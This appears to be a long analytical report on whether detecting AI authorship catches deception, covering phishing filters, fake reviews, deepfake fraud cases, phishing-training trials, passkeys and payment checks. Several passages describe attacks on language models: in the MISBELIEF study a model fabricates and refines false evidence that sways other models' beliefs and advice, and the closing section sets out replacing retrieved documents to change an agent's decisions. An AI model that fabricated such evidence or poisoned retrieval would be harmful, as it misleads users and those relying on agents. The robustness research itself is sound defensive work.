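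The most useful result would be how quickly the detection rate falls after a detector is updated. Suppose a maker updates its detector every 90 days, raising the detection rate to 95% each time. If the rate stays at 95% for 10 days, until evaders bring it down to 30%, it averages about 37% over the 90 days. If evaders need 60 days, the average is about 73%. A test on the day of the update would measure 95% in both cases.

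## Whether detecting AI authorship or falsehood catches deception

Even an authorship detector that nobody could evade might reveal very little about whether a post is deceptive, because much AI text is honest. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) documents the growing use of language models in newsmaking, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of web pages already contain some AI text.

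### When honest people use AI too

In this version of the earlier example, the platform's 100 million daily posts also include honest AI text. The shares below are illustrative. The detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.5% of human text.

| Kind of post | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, AI-written | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Honest, AI-written | 20,000,000 | 18,000,000 |
| Human-written | 79,900,000 | 399,500 |
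| Total | 100,000,000 | 18,489,500 |

Nearly 98% of the flags correctly identify AI-written posts, but only about 0.5% of the flagged posts are deceptive. If each flag took two minutes to check, the platform would need about 77,000 reviewers a day.

A better detector would hardly help. One that made no errors at all would flag 20.1 million posts, of which 100,000, or again about 0.5%, would be deceptive. What matters is how many honest people use AI:

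| Honest AI posts, as a share of all posts | Flags that fall on deceptive posts | The same, with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.3% | 100% |
| 1% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The example also favors the detector by assuming that AI writes all the deceptive posts. If people wrote another 100,000, the detector would flag only about 500 of those.

Statistics about how many deceivers use AI can make AI detection look better at catching deception than it is. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report that found signs of AI in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed. That figure could be right and phishing could still be only a tiny share of AI-written emails, if most offices use AI to write their ordinary mail.

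A detector that looks for deception directly can fail because an honest message and a deceptive one can be identical. A supplier and a fraudster could both write "Please pay the attached invoice by Friday", and only the fraudster would be lying. No amount of training would let software tell the two messages apart from the sentence alone. It would need other information, such as who sent the message or whose bank account is on the invoice.

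### Phishing filters

Chen and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, on public collections of human-written and AI-written messages. They scored each detector from −1 to 1, counting both missed phishing and false alarms, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on the AI-written messages. SecureNet, the best on human-written messages, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The exception, Phishing Email Agent, scored poorly on both, with 0.22 on human-written messages and 0.27 on AI-written ones.

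AI authorship may not fully explain the drop, because the human and AI messages came from different collections. The comparison between AI models was better controlled, since the models received the same prompts. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing messages written by DeepSeek's model, while XGBoost, a much weaker detector overall, caught 87.8%. A company that chose its filter by average score could be almost unprotected against phishing written by one popular model.

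A filter that learned from human mail to treat persuasive language as a warning sign could flag a lot of honest AI-written mail. Chen and colleagues measured 21 combinations of persuasive tactics, such as an appeal to authority together with a claim of scarcity. In human-written messages, all 21 were stronger in phishing than in honest mail. In AI-written messages, only two were, and twelve were slightly stronger in the honest mail. AI had made both kinds of message more persuasive, and for most combinations it had changed the honest ones more.

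Findings differ in other studies on how well filters catch AI-written phishing. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier work in which Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint became substantially less accurate after a language model reworded the phishing emails. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that its own detector works well on AI-written phishing. But the test used only 88 such emails, which the researchers picked by hand from about 300 because many of the others didn't look like real phishing. All 88 were phishing, so the result doesn't show how often the detector would flag an honest email written with AI's help.

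Chen and colleagues acknowledge that filters in real use also have information these tests leave out. In the August 2026 invoice fraud, for example, rewording the email would not have changed the mismatched sender address.

### Fake reviews and fake news

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked 288 people in the UK to sort 50 product reviews into real and fake. Half came from Amazon, and OpenAI's o1 model had written the rest to imitate ordinary customers. The participants were right 50.8% of the time. They caught 35.8% of the AI reviews and wrongly called 34.2% of the Amazon ones fake. If one review in ten were AI-written, about 10.4% of the reviews they called fake would be AI-written, barely more than the 10% expected from picking reviews at random.

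Seven language models did even worse on the same reviews. On average, they identified about 9% of the AI reviews and wrongly flagged about 17% of the Amazon ones. The models tended to classify long reviews as genuine, whereas people tended to doubt glowing ones.

The study's title is too strong in calling these reviews indistinguishable to machines, because the machines tested were general-purpose models from early 2025 with no special training. In an audit by Jabarian and Imas that included Amazon reviews, Pangram, a trained classifier, caught nearly all the AI texts. However, nobody had told the models that wrote those texts to imitate customers' spelling mistakes.

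A more basic problem is that Meng and colleagues equated "fake" with AI-written and counted every Amazon review as real. Yet they cite a 2023 UK government study which found that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, counting reviews that people were paid to write. Some of the "real" reviews may therefore have been deceptive, and a participant who correctly rejected one would have lost a point.

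Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy purchase verification. Verification works equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the review. It can't stop a seller from refunding customers who promise five stars, but it would require a real order for each fake review.

AI authorship used to be a better clue that a news article was fake. According to *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025), most AI-written news articles at first came from malicious users, so some researchers tried to find fake news by detecting AI text. The paper argues that this is inadequate now that newsrooms use the same models. It also notes that classifiers built to recognise human-written fake news do significantly worse on AI-written fakes.

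Its own method looks for traces that a deceptive prompt leaves in the probabilities of the model's words. This could separate honest from deceptive AI text if the prompts differ. But someone who gives a model false notes and asks for a news story may use the same instructions as an honest reporter, and then there would probably be no traces to find. Direct tests of whether fake-news classifiers penalise honest AI-written news are hard to find, so a newsroom can't assume that the classifiers treat such news fairly.

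### Claims with fabricated evidence

Software that checks claims depends on evidence, which deceivers can also fabricate. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this called MISBELIEF. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty. The hardest claims stayed close to the original article but changed its logic or left out important context. The model then invented supporting evidence for each claim, and criticised and revised that evidence until it looked credible.

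Other models then rated how strongly they believed each claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows average ratings for the hardest claims. The last column shows ratings given after GPT-4.1 had read the revised evidence and added a warning about what that evidence was meant to make the reader believe.

| Model | Claim alone | With first-draft evidence | With revised evidence | With revised evidence and a warning |
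|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 2.99 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 2.71 |

The revised evidence reduced the models' accuracy on these claims by between 43.8% and 82.5%. These are relative falls, so a model that began at 90% would fall to between about 16% and 51%. First-draft evidence had little effect and sometimes made models more sceptical. Wan and colleagues also put 800 requests for advice to GPT-5, and the revised evidence changed 29% of its suggestions, often from cautious to riskier ones.

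All of these models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool, although GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo and ended up almost as convinced. The test is also hard because it gives the models the false evidence and asks for a verdict. A fact-checker who could find the original article would be much more likely to notice how the claim differed from it.

The warnings lowered belief in every case, but not to its original level. They worked best when GPT-4.1 wrote them, the same model that had written the evidence. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the warnings instead, GPT-5's average rating fell only to 3.51. A defender usually won't know which model a deceiver used.

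Wan and colleagues show that GPT-5 could recognise about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim. But honest evidence also supports its claim, so this isn't the same as recognising deception. Because every claim in MISBELIEF is false, a warning that made models doubt everything would have looked like a success. To find out whether the warnings help, researchers would need to attach them to true claims with genuine evidence and measure how much belief in those claims falls.

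### What people can do unaided

In *Can Humans Tell?*, 1,054 participants couldn't reliably distinguish AI-written news texts from human-written ones, even when a small open model had produced the AI text. This matters because companies often expect human reviewers to catch what software misses. In *Interrupting the Chain*, 504 participants recognised AI texts as AI-written 58.4% of the time and recognised fake news 68.1% of the time. Both studies used the same online platform, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first.

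People who took longer than 34 seconds over a text judged its truth correctly 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster answers. Accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2% on the first ten texts to 60.9% on the third ten, while accuracy on AI authorship stayed near 56%. These are exploratory comparisons that don't account for differences between participants or for people dropping out. If the pattern is real, a moderator working through a long queue of flagged posts would get worse at judging fake news, which is the judgement the platform most needs.

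Familiarity with fake news may not help people much in judging a text's origin. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, analysed 154 participants from the same platform and found a moderate correlation of 0.35 between familiarity with fake news and accuracy about origin. In the larger analysis in *Interrupting the Chain*, the correlation was below 0.12, and participants who knew more about fake news were more suspicious but hardly more accurate.

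People can also be too suspicious of images and videos. Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI post them and discuss whether AI made them. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) examined 285 posts whose submitters already knew the answer and later revealed it. The community's overall verdict was right for 72.3% of the posts. The community missed 24 of the 119 AI items and wrongly called 55 of the 166 real ones AI.

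The odds of such a false accusation grew by about 16% a month over the year. Members also got better at catching AI items at a similar rate, so overall accuracy barely changed. Submitters chose the posts to challenge the community, so the posts are probably harder to judge than what people see in an ordinary feed.

About 70% of members' explanations relied on visual or audio cues, such as odd hands or lighting. Only 4% relied on tracing the item to its source, although such evidence was 4.3 times as common in summaries of the community's arguments. Tracing the source can also expose a real photograph with a false caption, which an authorship detector cannot do.

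Training can reduce false alarms. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US intelligence analysts in 2024. The analysts judged 40 images, had a 30-minute lesson and judged another 40. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Accuracy on real images rose by 14 points, while the improvement on AI images was small and could have been chance.

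The sample is small, so the true gain on real images could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 points. The second round came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show how long the skill lasts. It also doesn't show whether the skill works on images from newer generators. Still, the result is encouraging, because earlier training had often made people better at spotting fakes only by making them doubt real pictures too.

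### Where AI use is itself the deception

AI authorship can be strong evidence of deception when content is presented as something AI can't produce, such as a news photograph, which is supposed to record what was in front of a camera. Kamali and colleagues describe an AI-generated image, posted after a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, that showed severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail halted trains until it had carried out safety inspections, which delayed 32 services. Knowing that AI had made the image would have been a very good reason to doubt the damage, because few honest people would use a generated image to report real damage.

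The same can apply to invented reviewers and witnesses. A review is supposed to describe a customer's own experience, which a model doesn't have. But a real hotel guest may ask a model to translate or tidy up their review, and a real witness may do the same with a statement. How strongly AI authorship suggests deception therefore still depends on how common honest AI use is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has 100,000 reviews and 5,000 of them are AI-written fakes. Honest customers wrote some of the others with AI, and people wrote the rest without it. The detector again catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.5% of human text. If 1,000 honest customers used AI, about 77% of the flagged reviews would be fakes. If 20,000 did, the share would fall to about 20%.

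A review site could make AI authorship a better sign of deception by asking customers not to use AI. If most complied, reviews flagged as AI-written would more often be fake. The rule would disadvantage people who need help with the language, and the site would have to explain it clearly before punishing anyone for breaking it.

In academic peer review, the usefulness of AI detectors depends on what the rules prohibit. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that Pangram caught 98.3% of fully AI-written reviews and GPTZero 95.8%. Both had trouble with reviews that a person had written and AI had polished, so a flag is weak evidence of a violation if the conference allows polishing. If it bans all AI use, some polished reviews will pass as human. Authorship detection works best on reviews written entirely by AI, which are also the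 most serious breach.

### Detecting accounts instead of texts

Some deception is hard to detect in any single text. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local people who apparently had no idea who they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by these employees. An authorship detector that labelled this research human would have been correct, and a fact-checker might have found little wrong with it, although the centre was deceiving people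 about who controlled it.

The operators did use AI, for instance to create fake leaked documents. But NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI could see those reports, which readers of the centre's website would never have seen.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real outlets published under the false names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026). An editor who ran such an article through a detector might have got a verdict of "human" or "mixed". An honest freelancer who uses AI to improve their English would get the same verdicts, so the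 editor still would not have known whether the journalist existed.

OpenAI looks for patterns in what an account does, which its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes as focusing on behaviour instead of isolated exchanges with a model. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) gives an example in which accounts invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. The same accounts also asked the model to extract lists of usernames, polish work reports about the operation and write code to automate logins on several platforms. A marketing agency might make any of these three requests, but it would have no good reason to combine them with invented immigrant personas.

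Behaviour can also make a weak authorship flag useful. In the platform example, a flag is about 4.9 times as likely on a deceptive post as on an honest one, which raises the chance of deception from 0.1% to 0.5%. Suppose half of deceptive posts, but only one honest post in a thousand, come from accounts with a suspicious login pattern. The pattern alone would raise the chance to about 33%. If the two signals were independent, a post with both would have a 71% chance of being deceptive. They probably aren't fully independent, since honest businesses that automate their accounts are also likely to use AI for their posts.

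Deceivers can adapt their behaviour as well as their wording. Wei and colleagues survey attacks that include fake comments, artificial sharing and bots that learn when they can interact without being caught. No single company sees all of this activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models.

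It is hard to know how well this kind of detection works overall, because the campaigns a company reports catching don't show how many it missed or how many honest users it banned by mistake. Bans may also come too late to stop the most effective deception. According to NPR, OpenAI found that campaigns that placed false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Closing the Iranian operators' ChatGPT accounts didn't remove the articles that newspapers had already published.

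### A test with four groups

To test whether a detector catches deception, researchers need honest and deceptive content from both people and AI, matched for subject and length. The most revealing comparison is between the two honest groups. Suppose a fraud filter flags 1% of honest human emails and 10% of honest AI-written ones. If AI writes half of all honest email, the filter's false positive rate is 5.5%, and it will rise as more people use AI to write honest email, even if the filter and the fraudsters stay the same.

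Chen and colleagues' phishing test included honest and fraudulent messages written by both people and AI, but the four groups came from different collections. A better test would have people and AI each write an honest and a fraudulent message for the same business situations, and would include the sender details that a real filter would see.

For authorship detectors, a platform could investigate a random sample of flagged posts by other means, such as checking purchase records or contacting the author. With the proportions in the platform example, about five posts in a sample of 1,000 would be deceptive. If a review site found several hundred instead, AI authorship would be a good sign of deception there, at least until more honest customers started using AI to write their reviews.

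Tests of claim checkers should include true claims with genuine evidence and give the checker access to independent sources. Wei and colleagues also want evaluations to measure the risk from attackers with a stated budget, not just accuracy on a fixed collection. For MISBELIEF, that could mean limiting how many times the deceiver may revise the evidence. To test detection based on account behaviour, companies would have to let outside researchers examine a random sample of the accounts they banned, along with similar accounts they left open.

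## Whether checks before a decision stop deception

Clerks and recruiters can check a request before acting on it, even though they can't see the account records that expose an influence campaign. Three impersonation cases show what this check must do.

### Three impersonations

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. It invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. *Deepfake British firm Arup falls prey to $25m scam* reports that the employee suspected phishing at first, but believed the call was genuine because the supposed colleagues looked and sounded real. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million.

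The police believe the fraudsters prepared the whole conference beforehand from public video and audio, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9: Combating frauds involving deepfake* (2024), a written reply to legislators. The fraudsters gave their instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message. Nobody on the screen could react to anything the employee said, so one unexpected question might have exposed them. A call to the real chief financial officer could also have exposed them at any point before the last transfer.

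*Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes WhatsApp messages that a Ferrari executive received in July 2024 from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. A phone call followed, in a convincing imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller wanted help with a secret acquisition. The unfamiliar number and slightly mechanical intonation made the executive suspicious, so he asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

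The AI Incident Database's *‘Fake Applicants’ with AI-Made Faces… Infiltrating Japanese IT Company Interviews* (2026) describes the third case, a job interview that a Tokyo IT company held by video in March 2026. The applicant's résumé described him as a native Japanese speaker, but he said that his Japanese was poor and that he wanted to work remotely from overseas. When the interviewer explained that the job required commuting, he excused himself and left after about two minutes. The interviewer found only afterwards that the career on the résumé belonged to the head of another software company. Three organisations later analysed the recording and judged it a possible or probable deepfake. Nobody has established who the applicant was, though the case resembles schemes in which North Korean IT workers take foreign jobs under false names.

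The Arup employee was suspicious, but the fake itself removed the suspicion. The Ferrari executive was also suspicious and acted on it. The interviewer in Tokyo didn't need to suspect anything, because the company asked every applicant for that job to commute. Unlike a check prompted by suspicion, a built-in check doesn't depend on the recipient noticing something odd, so it happens every time, even when the recipient believes the deceiver completely.

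Three cases can't show how often either kind of check works. Newspapers hear about frauds that cost millions or fail in an amusing way, but rarely about smaller losses that companies keep quiet.

### Checking who is on the call

Visual checks are becoming less reliable. In its 2024 reply, the Hong Kong government passed on police advice to ask a caller to turn their head and to watch for anything abnormal in the picture. Less than two years later, Professor Echizen of Japan's National Institute of Informatics said in the AI Incident Database report that such gestures no longer reliably expose a deepfake to the naked eye. Visual checks still expose some deepfakes. In September 2026, the Taiwanese news site SETN described another Japanese interview, in which a chief executive noticed that an applicant's mouth and voice didn't match. The applicant blamed the connection, which an honest applicant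 might also have done.

A question about shared knowledge can expose an impostor however realistic the video looks. It takes a few seconds to ask, and the main drawback is that challenging one's boss is awkward. A company can make it less awkward by telling everyone that executives expect to be asked. But a fraudster who has read the executive's emails may know the answer, and the real executive may have forgotten it. The question also helps only if someone thinks to ask it.

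Requiring applicants to meet in person makes a fake face useless, but it also excludes honest applicants who live far away or can't travel. The deceiver can also try an employer with looser rules. The man whose identity the Tokyo applicant had used later received many messages from other companies that had an applicant with his name.

Deceivers can also send someone else in their place. An FBI alert, as reported in VPN Central's *North Korean IT worker exposed in interview after refusing anti-Kim remark*, describes helpers in the United States who receive company laptops, set up remote access and even attend interviews or meetings for the real workers. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a group that combined AI in interviews with a "laptop farm", a place where a helper keeps employers' computers running so that the workers seem to be in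 the United States. A single office visit is therefore weaker protection than daily attendance, which would require a separate helper for each job.

Some impostors get through. *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (Park, 2026) describes a suspected North Korean who was hired under a false identity and reportedly did the development work. An employer that judged such a worker only by the code might never see a reason to check the worker's identity.

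### How much phishing training helps

Companies commonly try to train their staff to be suspicious more often. They send simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake.

The strongest test of this method was an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025; not the Ho at the Vector Institute) reports the results. Each employee received a simulated phishing email about once a month. In four groups, employees who clicked got training that was either static or interactive, and either general or specific to the email. In the control group, those who clicked saw an ordinary error page.

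Training lowered the average failure rate by only about 2 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, since dull emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and the most tempting fooled more than 30%. The annual security course that all employees took made no detectable difference, no matter how recently they had completed it.

One reason is that only about 10% of recipients clicked in a typical month, so the other 90% saw no training, although more than half of all employees clicked at least once during the trial. Another is that people who saw the training mostly didn't read it. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24% of users completed the material.

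In a company of 1,000 people, 100 would click and at most 24 would finish the lesson. Ho, Mirian and colleagues found that people who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email. If each of the 24 would otherwise have had a 30% chance of clicking next time, the training would prevent roughly 24 × 0.3 × 0.19, or about 1.4 clicks in the whole company. The 19% may overstate the training's effect, because people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with.

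An earlier 15-month trial of about 14,000 employees at one company, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found that training might do harm. Among those offered voluntary training after a mistake, 801 clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 of those who got no training. A smaller follow-up by members of the same team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training. But emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well, so the benefit may come more from being reminded about phishing than from what the training teaches.

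Other studies are more favourable. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees through about 13,000 simulated emails and reported that susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months. It also found that about 70% of those who fell for one email didn't repeat the mistake.

The 70% is weaker evidence than it looks. Each employee received about ten emails. Someone who learned nothing and had a constant 4.1% chance of clicking on each email, the industry benchmark cited in the study, would still have about a 69% chance (0.959⁹) of clicking on none of nine further emails. The 52% fall is harder to dismiss, but by the study's own account, its design didn't remove every confounding factor. When one email can fool thirty times as many people as another, a change over time can easily result from which emails were sent. The San Diego trial avoids this problem because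 trained and untrained employees received the same emails.

The content of the lesson may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than teaching people rules did. The experiment tested people ten days later, but studies that Ho, Mirian and colleagues review found that knowledge from security training faded after a few months, or in one case after one month.

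Even a real improvement of 2 percentage points wouldn't hinder a fraudster much. If each of ten employees independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 65%. At 8% each, it is still 57%. The fraudster can more than make up the difference by writing a more tempting email, which a language model makes easy.

Training also takes up staff time and can cause stress. The San Diego trial measured clicks on phishing emails but not how often employees ignored genuine ones, so it can't show how much any extra caution disrupted legitimate business.

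### Warnings at the moment of action

People see a warning beside a suspicious email or on a payment screen when they need it, so they don't have to remember earlier training. In a 63-person study listed in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021), training by an instructor helped only when combined with a warning. That is encouraging, but the sample was small and all the participants were aged 19 to 30.

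A warning can appear even when the recipient suspects nothing, but it works only if the recipient heeds it. Someone who believes they have just seen the chief financial officer on a video call has a strong reason to think the software is wrong. The deceiver can strengthen that belief by mentioning in advance that the bank will show a routine warning. Warnings also interrupt honest users, who could learn to ignore them if false alarms are frequent.

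### Logins that can't be phished

Many phishing emails are after a password. A person who believes a fake login page will type in whatever it requests, including a one-time code from their phone, and the fraudster can immediately enter both on the real site. Passkeys and hardware security keys prevent this as follows:

1. When the user registers, their device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that website's domain. The site keeps the public key, and the private key stays under the device's control.
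2. At each login, the site sends a random challenge. The browser tells the device which domain the page really comes from.
3. The device signs the challenge only with the key for that domain, and the site checks the signature against the public key.

A fake site has a different domain, so the device has no matching key. Even a user who is completely convinced by the page can't give the fraudster a password or a reusable code. A better-written email doesn't help the fraudster, because the device compares only domains.

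The simulated emails in San Diego imitated two kinds of attack, one that steals login details and one that installs harmful software when someone opens a link. With a phishing-resistant login, clicking a link in the first kind of email would usually be harmless, but clicking one in the second could still infect the computer.

Honest users face some inconvenience. They have to register their devices and need a way back in if they lose one, and some older systems don't support the method. Deceivers can target the weakest alternative way into an account, such as a help desk that resets accounts over the phone or a site that still accepts a password as a backup. They can also use malicious software to take over a session after the user has logged in.

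A secure login also does not help when an authorized user does the wrong thing. The Arup employee who sent the money was entitled to use the firm's systems, and Rob Greig, its chief information officer, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that the fraud had compromised none of them.

### Checks on payments

Payment fraud therefore needs a check on the payment itself. The main options differ in how much they still ask of the person paying.

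| Check | How it works | Cost to honest users | How a deceiver could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory callback | Staff confirm the request on a number already on file | A few minutes for each payment, longer if the person is away | Change the number on file beforehand |
| Second approver | Someone else must release the payment | Staff time and slower payments | Deceive both people, or have the first persuade the second |
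| Payee-name check | The bank compares the name entered with the name on the account | Mismatches from typing errors and trading names | Use an account in a plausible name, or explain the mismatch in advance |
| Account database | The bank compares the account with those already reported for fraud | Wrongly listed accounts | Use an account that nobody has reported |
| Payment delay | The bank or company holds the money for a set time | Late payment of urgent bills | Keep the victim convinced until the time is up |

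A second approver adds little protection unless they check the request independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fake request would fool 20% of clerks and 20% of approvers. If the two judgements are independent, it fools both people 4% of the time. But if the approver just asks the clerk and hears that the chief financial officer gave the order in person, the figure could be close to 20%. Ho and colleagues at the Vector Institute recommend dual authorisation alongside callbacks for high-value actions. Having the approver ring the supposed sender would combine the two.

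A payee-name check is more likely to catch the forged ServiceNow invoice than the Arup fraud. A clerk who enters "ServiceNow" for an account that belongs to someone else should get a mismatch. An employee who believes they are funding a secret acquisition may expect to pay unfamiliar companies, and would enter the names the fraudsters supplied, which could match the accounts. The check's effect also depends on what the bank does after a mismatch. If the bank only displays a message, the customer still has to become suspicious. If it refuses the payment, even a customer who has been fooled can't send the money, but neither can a customer who mistyped the name of a legitimate payee.

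Hong Kong illustrates the limits of screening bank accounts for fraud. Its banking regulator has required banks to expand their use of Scameter, a police database, to spot suspicious accounts and alert customers, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9: Stepping up efforts to combat fraud* (2025). The government gives no figure for the payments this prevented. Fraudsters can replace an account once it is listed. In the first eight months of 2025, the police arrested 4,906 people for fraud and money laundering, and about 70% of them held "stooge" accounts, which people rent, lend or sell to criminals.

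Delaying a payment can help because money is hard to recover once it has been sent. In April 2025, police forces including Hong Kong's ran a joint operation covering more than 9,200 fraud cases, with total losses of over HK$1.5 billion. They intercepted about HK$160 million, roughly a tenth. A delay helps only if someone discovers the fraud before the money is sent, so it works best with a callback or a notice to a second person. A company can limit the inconvenience by holding only large payments to new accounts. Fraudsters could avoid the hold by splitting the sum into smaller payments, unless the rule counts the total. The Arup money went to five accounts in 15 transfers.

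### Supervised writing instead of detection

Teachers face a similar choice. They can try to work out whether AI wrote an essay, or they can change the assignment so that the grade depends on work they have seen the student do. In a supervised exam without internet access, the teacher doesn't need to be able to recognise AI text.

In *Beyond Detection: Rethinking Education in the Age of AI-writing*, Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov (2025) argue for redesigning assignments. They collect methods that teachers use, including short writing exercises in class, weekly drafts, very specific instructions and questions about recent news. They don't measure whether any of these methods reduces cheating.

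Some of the methods are less effective now because current models can search for yesterday's news, follow detailed instructions, and produce a set of weekly drafts as easily as a finished essay. Marina and colleagues also suggest using class exercises as samples of a student's natural style, so that a teacher can notice when later homework differs. This is still a form of detection, and a student can give a model the same samples to imitate. Writing in class protects a grade much better when the teacher grades that writing instead of using it to check homework.

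Supervised exams have drawbacks. They can't easily test whether someone can develop an argument over several weeks, and they may disadvantage students who write slowly in a second language or need special equipment. Students can also still use hidden devices or send stand-ins, as they could before AI. Teachers could instead let students write at home and then question them about the essay, which would take 25 hours for a class of 100 at 15 minutes each. A student could prepare by studying an essay that AI had written, but they would have to understand it to answer unexpected questions well, and that understanding is a large part of what the grade is meant to measure.

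### Suspicion compared with routine

The large trials suggest that phishing training, the usual way of making people more suspicious, has little or no benefit. AI is likely to make fraud harder to spot because it removes the clumsy wording and poor imitations that people can learn to notice.

The evidence for built-in checks includes passkeys, whose protection follows from their design, and the Tokyo interview, where an ordinary rule stopped an impostor whom nobody had yet identified. But none of the payment checks above has been tested in a trial as good as the San Diego one. Routine checks probably protect people better than their own suspicion does, though nobody can yet reliably say how much better for payment fraud.

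People can also bypass a routine. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with an invented video call in which a fake chief executive tells an employee that the normal process doesn't apply to a confidential deal, then says there is no time to check with the chief financial officer. If the real chief executive can waive the callback by phone, so can an impostor. The rule has to apply to the chief executive too, and the payment software should block the payment until someone has recorded the callback. Otherwise, the check depends in practice on an employee becoming suspicious.

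### Where nobody can hold the decision

A built-in check needs an action that can be paused, a person or system with the authority to pause it, and an independent source to compare the request with. Payments, logins and hiring usually have all three. A romance scam may shape a victim's beliefs for months, but a bank can still hold the transfer when the victim tries to send money.

Voting lacks the second, because no official may question voters about what persuaded them before they cast their ballots. A voter who hears that a polling station has closed can check the election authority's website, but may not think to. Forming an opinion doesn't involve a decision point at all. Ferrara adds that deceivers can now show different stories to different small groups, so a correction may never reach the people who saw the original. In these cases people still have to rely on content credentials,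 journalists, platforms and their own judgement.

### A trial against detection

A company could compare detection with a built-in check on payments by randomly assigning its finance teams to four conditions: the usual procedure, a detector that warns staff, a compulsory callback, or both the detector and the callback. It would assign whole teams because colleagues who sit together would copy each other's habits. Testers would mix simulated attacks and matching honest requests into routine work, and block the simulated payments before any money left.

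The main results would be each group's attack prevention rate and benign pass-through rate. Testers should also record how long honest payments took and how often staff skipped the callback. They would need about 430 attacks in each group, or about 1,700 in total, to distinguish a 90% prevention rate from a 95% rate, and more if members of a team behaved alike. If 200 clerks each faced one simulated attack a month, the test would take about nine months, slightly longer than the San Diego trial.

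Halfway through the test, the testers should let the attackers adapt to the defences. If attackers learned to evade the detector but still couldn't pass the callback, the company would have good reason to spend its money on the callback. If staff kept skipping the callback for people who sounded like the boss, the detector's warnings might still prevent some of the resulting losses, and the results from the group with both defences would show how many.

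## Whether AI systems can decide soundly on deceptive material

Decision robustness is much easier to measure in AI systems than in people, but guaranteeing it is harder. Testing payment checks on 200 clerks would take about nine months, while an AI system can work through 200 simulated requests in a day. Testers can also give the system the same request twice, once with honest documents and once with a false one among them, and clear its memory in between. A clerk who has already seen an invoice can't judge it again as if it were new.

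### How a false document changes a decision

Many AI systems look things up before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The system searches the web or a company's files and picks the most relevant passages, often about ten.
2. It gives those passages to a language model together with the user's question.
3. The model writes an answer based on what it has read.

An agent repeats these steps, choosing each search based on the last one's results, and may finish with an action such as making a payment.

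Suppose an accounts agent handles 1,000 requests, reads ten documents for each, and decides 900 correctly. Testers then replace one document per request with a false one, and 90 of the 900 correct decisions become wrong. The change rate for one replacement is 10%:

change rate = correct decisions that become wrong after *k* replacements / all decisions that were correct before

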